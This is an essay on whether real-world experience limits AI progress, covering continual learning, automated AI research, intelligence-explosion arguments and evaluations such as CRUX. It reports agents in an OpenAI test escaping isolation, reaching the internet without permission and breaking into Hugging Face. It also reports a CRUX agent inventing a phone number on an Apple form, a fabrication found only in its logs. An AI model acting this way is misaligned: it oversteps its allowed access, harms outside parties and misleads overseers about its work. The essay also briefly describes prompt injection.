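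Patel agrees that AI needs to learn on the job, but he rejects a claim that people often confuse with this one, that firms are slow to adopt AI mainly because their managers are old-fashioned. In his view, the models lacked an ability that firms need. He thought that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

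Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the difference between models and people is one of degree. He said people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and changing a lot in response. Reinforcement learning can work the same way, but current systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt. He thought some more training would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, and that other weaknesses held models back more in most useful work.

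Greenblatt also estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. He expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ operations soon, enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes. A system that learned as much from each example as the best people do, using the same amount of computation, would quickly become vastly superhuman. He therefore expects that developers will either fall short of human data efficiency for some time or have to use more computation on each example.

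Developers could also retrain a model more often. In another reply to Patel, one of the writers of *AI 2027* describes this as the scenario's first step. The company trains the model on new records of its work every week, then every day, and only later finds a more elegant method. The writer gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, expecting automated research to have sped up progress by then.

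Frequent retraining runs into "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network gets worse at old tasks as it learns new ones (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025, *Introducing Nested Learning*). Storing a new client's preferences may change weights that helped the model write good French. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) proposes a remedy in which the model first holds new information in short-term memory. During a "sleep" phase, it takes in nothing new, moves that information into previously unused weights, and practises on examples it generates itself.

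Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* reports that a model trained this way learned several unfamiliar languages in turn with almost no loss of the earlier ones. The result is promising, but learning a translation task is much simpler than learning how a hospital works, and Google has published the method as research, not as part of a product. Sutton, who has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, is more confident, calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

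Most AI agents in 2026 keep lessons outside their weights, in notes and saved procedures. After failing to use a tool, for example, an agent can rewrite its instructions and follow the new version next time. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests eleven variants of leading models, with their weights frozen, on long sequences of office-like tasks. It concludes that continual learning remains a key challenge for the software built around the models. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) uses six kinds of work with hidden patterns that pretraining can't reveal, so a model can improve only by learning from earlier cases. The six include software engineering and epidemic forecasting, according to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), which tests whether agents carry lessons from one machine-learning project to the next. These are much better tests of the experience bottleneck than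 an ordinary exam, where a model can do well using what it already knows, without learning anything.

### Ten thousand copies at work

If developers solve continual learning, Patel expects copies of a model to combine what they learn, so that one system in effect learns every job at once, which no human worker can do. If 10,000 copies each worked eight hours a day, together they would gather 80,000 hours of experience daily, or 40 working years at 2,000 hours a year. A problem that a person meets once in a 40-year career would come up about once a day across the copies.

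This seriously challenges the claim that experience has to build up slowly. A system working for thousands of insurers would soon see hundreds of undocumented file formats. It still couldn't know the next insurer's format in advance, but it could learn to ask about undocumented formats before changing the payroll program.

The 40 years are not as varied as one person's 40 years, however. If 10,000 copies decide on loans in the same year, they learn a lot about how borrowers differ, but they all see the same interest rates and the same level of unemployment. Statisticians have a simple formula for this. If the results of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, then for estimating an average, *n* copies provide as much information as

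n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, 10,000 copies are worth about 99, and a million are worth about 100. Beyond a certain point, adding copies teaches the system almost nothing about how loans do on average, and it has to wait for a different year.

A better learner also has to wait for results. If it takes a year to find out that a loan is bad, 10,000 copies of the learner have to wait a year, just as one would. If each round of lending depends on the results of the last, five rounds take five years. Copies can try different policies at the same time, which may reduce the number of rounds. But they can also make the same mistake 10,000 times before the first result arrives, so a careful bank would start with a few copies. That brings back the problem of small early rounds, at least where mistakes are expensive.

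### Recordings and corrections

AI systems could also learn from the experience of people who already do the work well. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) proposes that a company pay enough people to let it record them doing whatever it wants to automate, then add the recordings to the next training run. The pseudonymous author thinks this shifts the burden of proof to anyone who claims that AI can't learn a particular job.

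Recording people at work could be affordable. At $50 an hour, recording 1,000 people for a 2,000-hour year would cost $100 million and produce two million hours of recordings. Recordings are well suited to capturing knowledge that people use but never wrote down. A camera on the hospital ward would show the nurses phoning the pharmacy, but not why they did it unless somebody explained. A system trained only to copy the nurses could also still go wrong after its first mistake.

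Getting permission to record people at work is harder than paying for their time. A nurse can agree to let a company record her, but she can't agree for her patients, and a lawyer can't give away a client's secrets. Removing names may protect a patient, but it doesn't hide an insurer's method of pricing a risk from competitors who would like to know it. People may also behave differently when they're recorded. If the phone calls to the pharmacy break a hospital rule, the nurses might stop making them on camera. Employers and governments can change most of these rules, though, so the rules are a weaker limit than the wait for a drug trial.

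Companies have started selling systems that let AI models learn from ordinary use. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, an 18-person start-up, lets clients connect an open model to their workplace software, collect feedback and retrain the model automatically. Its clients include Harvey and Rogo, which use it to teach models to analyse contracts and value companies. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) describes a different approach, in which a separate model learns a firm's undocumented practices and uses them to improve the instructions given to a standard model. Both descriptions come from the companies themselves, and neither article gives an independent measure of how well the systems learn.

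If a client keeps its lessons inside the firm, it protects its secrets but gives up much of the benefit of pooling. The system may then learn from 50 copies instead of 10,000. A developer could try to share general lessons, such as to ask about file formats, while keeping the details private. But the two aren't always easy to separate, particularly when the general lesson is what the client wants to keep secret.

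Feedback from users also differs from feedback from the world. A lawyer can correct a contract within minutes, but a court may not test the disputed clause for years. Training on the corrections is fast, but it teaches the system what lawyers believe will hold up. Silver and Sutton argue that such advance judgements prevent a system from discovering strategies that its human raters don't appreciate, so they want agents to learn from results, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam marks. Matching a good human reviewer would already be valuable for much office work, but to do better, the system would have to wait for the results.

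### Where a better learner still has to wait

The AI Futures Project says it treats social knowledge "the same as any other skill". This is plausible for negotiation, which people get better at with practice, and for finding patterns in history that scholars have missed. It is much less plausible for predicting the effects of a policy that no one has tried.

The difficulty is easiest to see with Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change the odds between two theories:

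new odds = old odds × P(evidence | first theory) / P(evidence | second theory).

Suppose two theories of retirement agree about every past pension reform but disagree about what would happen if a government raised the pension age to 75. All the existing evidence is equally likely under both theories, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A more efficient learner can't settle the question by studying the same records harder. It might notice an old reform that distinguishes the theories after all, or design a small trial that does, and either could save years, but the deciding result still has to come from an actual reform or trial.

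Chance sets another limit, which the teenage driver hardly faces. When a learner turns the wheel, the car responds immediately and almost exactly as it did the last time, so 20 hours contain thousands of clear lessons. Now consider a drug that reduces deaths from 10 percent of patients to 8 percent. Among 20 patients, one would expect 2 deaths without the drug and 1.6 with it, and no doctor could see the difference. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual standard of significance, each group in a trial needs about

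7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200

patients. Better measurements, or an early sign that reliably predicts death, could reduce this number. Thinking harder about the same deaths couldn't reduce it much, because the uncertainty comes from the patients and not from the learner.

The premise about future learners is therefore weak for work like driving or drafting contracts, where feedback is quick and clear or good examples already exist. It is much stronger for new drugs and untried policies. Silver and Sutton expect learning from experience to produce superhuman agents, but they write that a new drug would still need trials that nobody can complete overnight, and that such delays may provide a "natural brake" on AI's improvement of itself. The delays would slow that improvement only where it depends on slow results from the physical world, and researchers can test many new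 learning methods entirely on computers.

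## Whether automated AI research could remove the limit

AI research is one of the few fields where a system might get nearly all the experience it needs in a laboratory. A researcher can change a training method, train a small model with it and often see the result the same day, without involving patients or customers. AI companies can also use a new model in their own research as soon as it works, whereas a better computer chip takes years to design and manufacture.

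The argument that AI could quickly overcome the experience bottleneck has two steps. First, AI systems take over AI research and speed it up, which is called recursive self-improvement. Second, this research produces systems that learn so efficiently that they can master medicine, law or any other field with very little real-world experience. If both steps work, the slow pace of gathering experience would no longer limit AI progress.

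### How research could speed itself up

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the first step, assuming the amount of computer hardware stays fixed. Suppose a company's researchers are AI systems, and they find a way to run themselves on half the computing power. The company can then run twice as many of them on the same chips, and all of them can look for the next improvement. But improvements tend to get harder to find, because researchers make the easy ones first.

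Which effect wins depends on the return to research, *r*, which is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a day, each doubling of efficiency takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Return to research (*r*) | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
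|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16 months | 22 months | 29 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 8.5 months |
| 1.9 | 8.6 months | 6.2 months | 4.5 months |

In the last row, infinitely many doublings would fit into about three and a half years, so the pattern would have to end before then for some other reason.

Ho and Whitfill estimated the range of 1.2 to 1.9 from the history of three subfields of AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) relies on this range. It is by Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that if *r* stayed in this range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's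 pace would take about five weeks. They stress that the data are limited, and the estimates come from research that people did.

Computing power and training time could also limit automated AI research. Chan and colleagues think that if larger models require proportionally larger experiments, which need more computing power, improvements in software alone could not sustain the acceleration. Nobody outside the companies knows whether larger models do require larger experiments. A large training run can also take three months or more, although that is short compared with a drug trial.

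AI experiments can also do harm outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tasks, each meant to be isolated from the others. As Chan and colleagues recount, agents found a way to coordinate, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When OpenAI added restrictions on one class of models in August, that class's use of computing power fell by 59 percent in a week, but increased use by other models offset most of the drop. Harmful errors can therefore slow AI research too, though this delay lasted only weeks.

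### From AI research to other fields

Even if the first step works completely, the second doesn't follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities. An AI system might become very good at making training cheaper and use that skill to make the next system even better at it, without ever learning anything about running a hospital ward.

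The usual measure of algorithmic progress doesn't show whether models need less data. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency by how much computing power a model needs to reach a given level of ability. A method that cuts the computing power to a tenth may still need just as many examples of real legal work. Computing efficiency and data efficiency often improve together, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an analysis by Ho and co-authors in which most past algorithmic progress also let models learn more from the same data. But a thousandfold gain in computing efficiency doesn't imply an equal gain in data efficiency.

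Automated researchers could work directly on making models learn more efficiently. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning after release. That would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. To search for such algorithms, the system would need tests of how fast a model learns something unfamiliar. Developers can build many such tests on a computer, using invented languages or programs with hidden rules.

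A model that learned thousands of invented worlds quickly might also learn a hospital ward quickly, but nobody could be sure until it had worked on one. If it did badly, the researchers would need access to the ward to find out what their tests had left out. The second step therefore depends on transfer, like Cotra's proposal to train an AI lawyer on video games, except that AI systems would design the games.

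Chan and colleagues concede part of this, although they are writing to persuade governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. They write that advances in fields such as biology might have to rely on "slower, noisier, or costlier real-world feedback". They also accept that even AI systems better than people at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time.

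### Gradual but possibly fast

Narayanan and Kapoor gave three replies to the idea of runaway AI research in their 2025 essay. One is their general point that AI's effects depend on deployment. This may be true, but it isn't an objection to either step of the fast argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that researchers crowd around popular ideas. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, but the field neglected neural networks for decades, and one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of the last ten years. They cite a study by Chu and Evans of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more difficulty gaining attention in fields that publish more papers. Automation could make this worse, because a million copies of one model may all rate the same ideas as promising. But a company could also assign a tenth of the copies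 to unfashionable ideas, since they would have no careers to protect. The AI Futures Project accepts that conformity might one day slow AI research but sees no sign of this in the current pace.

"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that AI development already relies heavily on AI, so automation will probably keep increasing gradually, without a single moment at which self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no such moment, but replies that exponential growth is also continuous. It compares this growth to the face of Mount Everest, which has no jumps but is very steep. A quantity that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year without any sudden jump. The two sides therefore disagree about how fast the change will be, and the gradual automation seen so far is compatible with either forecast.

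By July 2026, Narayanan was willing to suppose that a company might achieve recursive self-improvement within a year. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he argues that this could mean very different things. At one extreme, a language model proposes many small changes to the design or the data, and a program tests them and keeps whatever works. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", after the established practice of automatically trying different training settings. At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas go into AI.

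He expects near-term self-improvement to resemble the first extreme. It might greatly improve speed and efficiency, which a program can measure, but he doubts it will do the same for creativity, which nobody knows how to test well. This contrast is similar to the distinction between narrow and broad capabilities. He presents his ideas about creativity as hypotheses.

Narayanan also thinks that a surprising number of tasks have limits no intelligence can overcome, and that people are already close to those limits. For example, exact weather forecasts a year ahead are practically impossible because tiny errors in measuring today's weather grow until the forecast is useless. But he names few other such tasks and doesn't say how many there are, so it is hard to know how much valuable work they include.

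### What the companies measure

AI companies have published several measures of how much of their research AI does. Chan and colleagues report that, at Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the share of work AI does is not a measure of how much faster research goes, since AI could take over many tasks that weren't causing delays.

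Anthropic has been more cautious about speed. In its August risk report, summarized in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures the abilities of AI models, noted, however, that Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and inferred that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He says others at METR disagree.

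These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher's output can double while the research as a whole speeds up less. As with writing and construction, the part that AI doesn't speed up sets the limit. If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole project becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that something like this has already happened at Anthropic, where human review of the code became the next constraint.

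OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI says overall progress probably won't rise as fast as these measures. It aims to have a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028.

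Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how close the loop is to sustaining itself. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. By their estimate, making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by 6.5 points. If each extra point increases research effort by a proportion *x*, progress accelerates without further human labour or computing power when

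r × x × 6.5 > 1.

They take *r* to be about 1, so each point would have to add at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff using a similarly recent model estimated that it made them four times as productive. That works out to about 9 percent per point, well short of the 15 percent needed.

This result depends heavily on *r*. With *r* at 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues use, the threshold falls to about 8 percent, and a fourfold gain, if real, would just exceed it. But Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) warns that staff surveys of this kind are hard to calibrate. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4 percent per point, below both thresholds. An average over the 16 points would not show a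 recent increase, however, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising.

None of these figures directly measures the loop, which would require showing how much an improvement in one model speeds up work on the next. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that existing evaluations do not identify this effect. Outsiders also have to rely on what companies choose to publish, which CSET's *When AI Builds AI* calls "patchy".

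### Two papers the original authors rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study from Narayanan and Kapoor's own group, tested whether agents could carry a research project through to the end. It gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper.

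The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed machines and produced two complete papers, although 9 of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own early ones, but the agents then dropped promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious weaknesses in the drafts, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

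A second run on the table question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar results, but the agent used up its model budget in just over two days. Better training might fix some of these faults. The AI reviewers rejected nearly all the drafts, so developers could perhaps use their verdicts to train better researchers. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so the reviewers might reject everything regardless of quality.

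The study covered only two questions, a small sample. The graders had already answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that AI had written the papers. The team also had to fix a software fault, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing, and it could not test Anthropic's strongest model. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They released the reviews and most of the records so that others can check their interpretation. The study is good evidence that these agents couldn't replace the researchers on these questions, but weaker evidence about AI progress as a whole, since companies may make much of their progress by improving things a program can score.

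### Choosing better experiments

The agents tended to discard good ideas after poor tests, but this set them back only a few days. In medicine, a badly chosen test can waste ten years, so an AI system that chose experiments very well would be valuable even if it couldn't speed any of them up.

Suppose one in ten candidate drugs works, and each trial takes ten years. A company that picks at random and tests one drug at a time needs ten trials on average to find a good one, or 100 years. A better researcher who raises the odds to one in three cuts the search to 30 years, and a perfect researcher cuts it to 10. But if the company can afford to test all ten drugs at once, the search takes ten years however well it chooses. Better choices would then only save money and reduce the number of patients given drugs that don't work.

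Some problems allow much larger reductions in testing. A test with a yes-or-no answer can at best rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so ten tests can pick out one possibility from about 1,000. When one of 1,000 successive changes has broken a program, programmers test the version halfway through to see which half contains the fault, then repeat the process on that half. AI research has many problems of this kind, but drug trials have few, because doctors can't give a patient 500 drugs at once and the failure of one drug often reveals little about the others.

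A good researcher could also shrink a trial like the one that needed about 3,200 patients per group to detect a fall in deaths from 10 percent to 8 percent. If the researcher could identify patients with a 40 percent risk of death, and the drug also reduced their risk by a fifth, the same formula gives

7.84 × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.32 × 0.68) / 0.08² ≈ 560

patients per group. Finding 560 people takes less time than finding 3,200, but the trial would leave open whether the drug is worth its side effects for people at lower risk.

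The largest saving in time would come from an early sign that predicts the final result. If a blood test after six months reliably predicted who would be alive in five years, each trial could end four and a half years sooner. But such signs can mislead. In 1989, doctors stopped part of a large American trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, which were the early sign, but patients taking them were dying more often than those taking a placebo. An AI system with a better model of the heart might have predicted this, but doctors would still have needed a trial that counted deaths to confirm the prediction.

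How long researchers must wait for results depends mostly on the disease. Britain's RECOVERY trial took about three months in 2020 to show that dexamethasone, a steroid, reduced deaths among some patients hospitalized with Covid-19, partly because it counted deaths within 28 days. A drug meant to prevent dementia 20 years later can't be judged that quickly unless researchers already have a reliable early sign of whether it works.

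## Observations that would tell the two views apart

An observation can help decide between the two views only if it is more likely under one than the other. A drug trial that takes ten years wouldn't help, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect such delays, and so do researchers who think AI could soon speed up its own development tenfold.

Bayes' rule shows how much such an observation should change a belief. Suppose someone starts out giving the experience bottleneck a 50 percent chance of being real. The probabilities in the middle columns are invented:

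| Observation | Probability if the bottleneck is real | Probability if it is not | Belief in the bottleneck afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has had little effect on the economy by 2030 | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| New systems do poor work on their first day in unfamiliar workplaces | 95% | 50% | 66% |
| New systems do good work on their first day in unfamiliar workplaces | 5% | 50% | 9% |

Slow economic impact hardly changes the belief, because hospitals and courts could take decades to reorganise around a system that needed no practice. Watching for longer doesn't help much either, because ten slow years probably have the same cause and so are closer to one observation than to ten. Someone who treated each year as a new observation with the same two probabilities would end up at 85 percent.

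Some people who doubt the bottleneck also expect slow effects at first. Cotra and Narayanan discussed a scenario that worries Cotra, in which companies use AI almost entirely for their own research, and the effects on everyone else come late and suddenly. The economy would look much as Narayanan predicts until shortly before those effects arrived, even though he was wrong.

If an AI system did good work on its first day in a new office, that would be much more informative than if it did poor work. Many weaknesses besides a lack of experience could make it do badly, but it is hard to see how it could do well if it needed long practice there.

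Narayanan thinks the claim that the outside world limits AI's speed is too broad to test with the yes-or-no questions forecasters usually bet on. He would rather have each side name a set of indicators, gather the data and judge which worldview fits them better. People can easily judge in their own favour, so it helps that in April 2025 he named several results that would count against his view.

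### Whether skills from games carry over

The two views differ on how well models will generalise from games to open-ended tasks. If the experience bottleneck is real, a model that has practised on millions of games and programs should still need many real cases before it can do legal work dependably. If Cotra's suggestion is right, it should need few, and each new generation should need fewer than the last.

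By late 2026 there are signs that AI skills carry over to new settings. GPT-6 Astra, for example, succeeded in standing up bottles with robot arms. AI agents also acted on real computer systems outside their tests in 2026. This shows that skills can carry over from test environments to real software, but not to work with clients or patients.

How much of this is transfer remains disputed. Cotra pointed out that nobody outside the AI companies can tell how different a test is from a model's training, because the companies don't disclose what they train on. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, explain that this problem is getting worse because a task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for reinforcement learning, and some software platforms are now used for both. A model that does well on a new spreadsheet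 test may therefore have practised on hundreds of very similar spreadsheets.

A company could settle much of this by training two models that differ only in whether they practise on games and code, then counting how many legal cases each needs to reach a given error rate. The comparison would have to extend to low error rates, because a head start and a lasting gain in learning speed look the same early on.

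### A capability built mostly in a laboratory

Narayanan also told Cotra that the most convincing evidence to him would be a real-world capability developed purely or mostly in a laboratory. If the bottleneck is real, this should work only where developers have exact rules or good records, and elsewhere the system should run into problems they didn't anticipate. Critics expect a sufficiently general system to handle most of those problems the first time it encounters them.

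Robots that learned cartwheels in simulation pass a weak version of this test. Driverless cars don't, because they drove millions of miles on real roads. An experiment from CRUX, a project that Narayanan, Kapoor and many co-authors introduced in April 2026, comes closer. CRUX gives AI agents long, messy tasks in the real world and studies in detail what they do. For the first task, an agent had to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store.

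Writing the app was easier than publishing it, which required the agent to obtain signing certificates, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's compliance forms and deal with Apple's reviewers. The agent consisted of Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenClaw, a program that lets a model operate a computer for days at a time. Setup took about eight hours of human work, and the researchers did two dry runs that stopped before submission.

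In the main run, the agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth, which was avoidable, happened because the agent had lost track of where it had stored some login details. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent changed how it checked, unprompted, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

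The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's form, although it had asked for help with other missing information. Kapoor and colleagues found this only by reading its logs, and they suspect that telling the agent it was being evaluated may have discouraged it from asking. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing.

This is moderately good evidence against the idea that an agent must practise in each real setting before it can do anything useful there. But Apple publishes instructions for submitting apps, and many developers have described the process online, so much more of the knowledge the agent needed was written down than in a typical office. The reviewers also raised no serious objections, so the run didn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection.

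A single success shows that an agent can do a task, but it gives little evidence of how often the agent would succeed. Even a success rate of 5 percent is just compatible with one success in one trial at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Kapoor and colleagues accept this limitation. They designed CRUX to give early warning of what agents can do at their best, and they recommend also reporting success rates where researchers can afford the extra runs.

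The timing also illustrates why capability and diffusion need to be measured separately. The agent worked for about 0.3 percent of the ten days and spent the rest waiting in Apple's queue, where a much better agent would have waited just as long.

### An assistant that works out of the box

Cotra asked Narayanan what he would think if, in 2025 or 2026, someone released a fairly general personal assistant that could send emails and book flights well enough that he would want to use it. He said it would be a big shift. When GPT-4 came out, he recalled, people expected such agents within a week because they thought capability was the only obstacle. They then ran into unreliability, high costs, missing context and prompt injection, in which a stranger uses text on a web page to trick an agent into following their instructions. If developers overcame all these barriers within a year or two, even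 for one application, he would want to understand how.

He would also accept a slow and expensive version. When Cotra described an agent that was reliable only because it checked everything three times, at a price no customer would pay, he said it would be "super convincing". So a failure on this test can't be blamed on cost.

If assistants are unreliable because they lack hands-on experience, they should become dependable one field at a time, as developers learn from real use in each. If Cotra is right that the cause is a few weak general abilities, reliability could improve in many fields at once.

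*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the measurements behind Narayanan's capability-reliability gap. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks. One has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. The other simulates customer service for an airline, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest.

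Each agent attempted every task five times, with the models' randomness turned off where possible. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the data format and made tools fail 20 percent of the time. They also asked each agent how confident it was that it had succeeded, and had another model check whether the agent had broken any rules, such as by refunding the wrong amount.

To separate consistency from accuracy, they averaged

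(2p − 1)²

over all tasks, where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that always solves the same 70 percent of tasks scores 1. One that has a 70 percent chance on every task scores 0.16 in the long run, though with only five attempts luck would raise its expected score to about 0.33. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

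*New Paper*, a February 2026 summary by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan of their work, gave scores of 30 to 75 percent for this measure. They later corrected an error in the calculation, so those figures are out of date, but they still found this the hardest of their consistency measures on both sets of tasks.

The other results are more mixed. Most models recovered well when a tool failed, but several did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded a request. Newer models were better at judging how often they succeed overall, but on the web tasks they were mostly worse at telling which of their answers were wrong. A user needs that information to decide what to check.

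The study covers only two kinds of task, with one way of running the agents on each, and its models predate GPT-6 Astra. Rabanser and colleagues also say they could be wrong about the importance of reliability, because if agents became accurate enough, it might not matter that their few errors were unpredictable. They think unsupervised, high-stakes work would require 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day would make one error a day at the lower figure and one every 100 days at the higher.

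A straight line through their reliability scores would reach 100 percent in about three years. They doubt progress will follow that line, because they expect going from 99 to 99.9 percent to be about as hard as going from 90 to 99. If each such step took two years, for instance, an agent that is 90 percent reliable today would need six years to reach 99.99 percent.

The study is weaker evidence for the experience bottleneck than it first appears. It shows that agents are unreliable, which Cotra also believes, but it can't show whether practice would make them dependable, because the agents had no chance to learn from one task to the next. Repeating the study every few months could help decide between her explanation and Narayanan's. Cotra would probably be right if general training improved consistency, robustness and self-knowledge together, including on tasks that no company had deployed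 agents to do.

In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, being automated, and doing high-stakes work. An assistant that spends its owner's money unsupervised would have all three, so by his account nobody had passed the test by then. The CRUX agent took eight hours to set up, so it wasn't an out-of-the-box assistant either. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that OpenClaw's security risks could limit its use even as models improve. It is still disputed how much supervision an assistant can need and still pass the test. Many people might be happy with one that asks before every payment, but it wouldn't meet Narayanan's standard for automation.

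### Forecasting and persuasion

"AI as Normal Technology" also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple software tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. It made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. It argued that chance and human stubbornness limit how well anyone can do these tasks, and that skilled people are already close to that limit.

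The prediction about persuasion looks weaker than it did in 2025. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford released a preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. In their research, AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations, which is a meaningful lead by ordinary standards.

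But neither result quite tests what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Someone who changes their mind after a debate usually loses nothing. Donating costs money, so it is a better test, but donors may be glad to have supported a good cause. An experiment that tried to talk people into handing their savings to a fraudster would be much closer to the prediction, but no ethics committee would approve it.

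The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular forecasting test called ForecastBench. In October 2025, it reported that the best model still trailed superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The model's error score was 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. A linear trend through earlier scores projected that models would catch up in late 2026.

Even if AI systems have caught up with individual experts, the prediction could still hold, because they might not clearly beat a team with software. ForecastBench also includes many questions about subjects such as economic data, which come out far more often than election results. One of the projects that Kapoor and colleagues list trained models to forecast golf tournaments, which are also far more frequent than elections. A system can learn from hundreds of tournaments, but a country may hold only a few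 national elections in a decade.

Neither prediction is a good test of the experience bottleneck. If AI became much better than people at persuasion, that would refute the claim that people are near the limit, but the AI might have gained its skill from its many conversations with users. The result would count against the bottleneck only if the system had learned to persuade without such feedback.

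### Why firms may wait for other reasons

A firm might leave a capable system unused because the law requires a licensed professional, because the system costs too much, or because a person has to be accountable for mistakes. None of these reasons depends on how the system learned, but each can make it look as though the system lacks experience.

Software engineering is a useful case because few laws restrict who may write a program and programmers have adopted AI unusually quickly. AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, a newsletter essay from June 2026, divides the work into three layers: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that engineers have checked and can answer for. In the insurer's payroll system, AI could write the new program, but people would still choose which employees' cases it must handle and be accountable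 if it failed to pay them.

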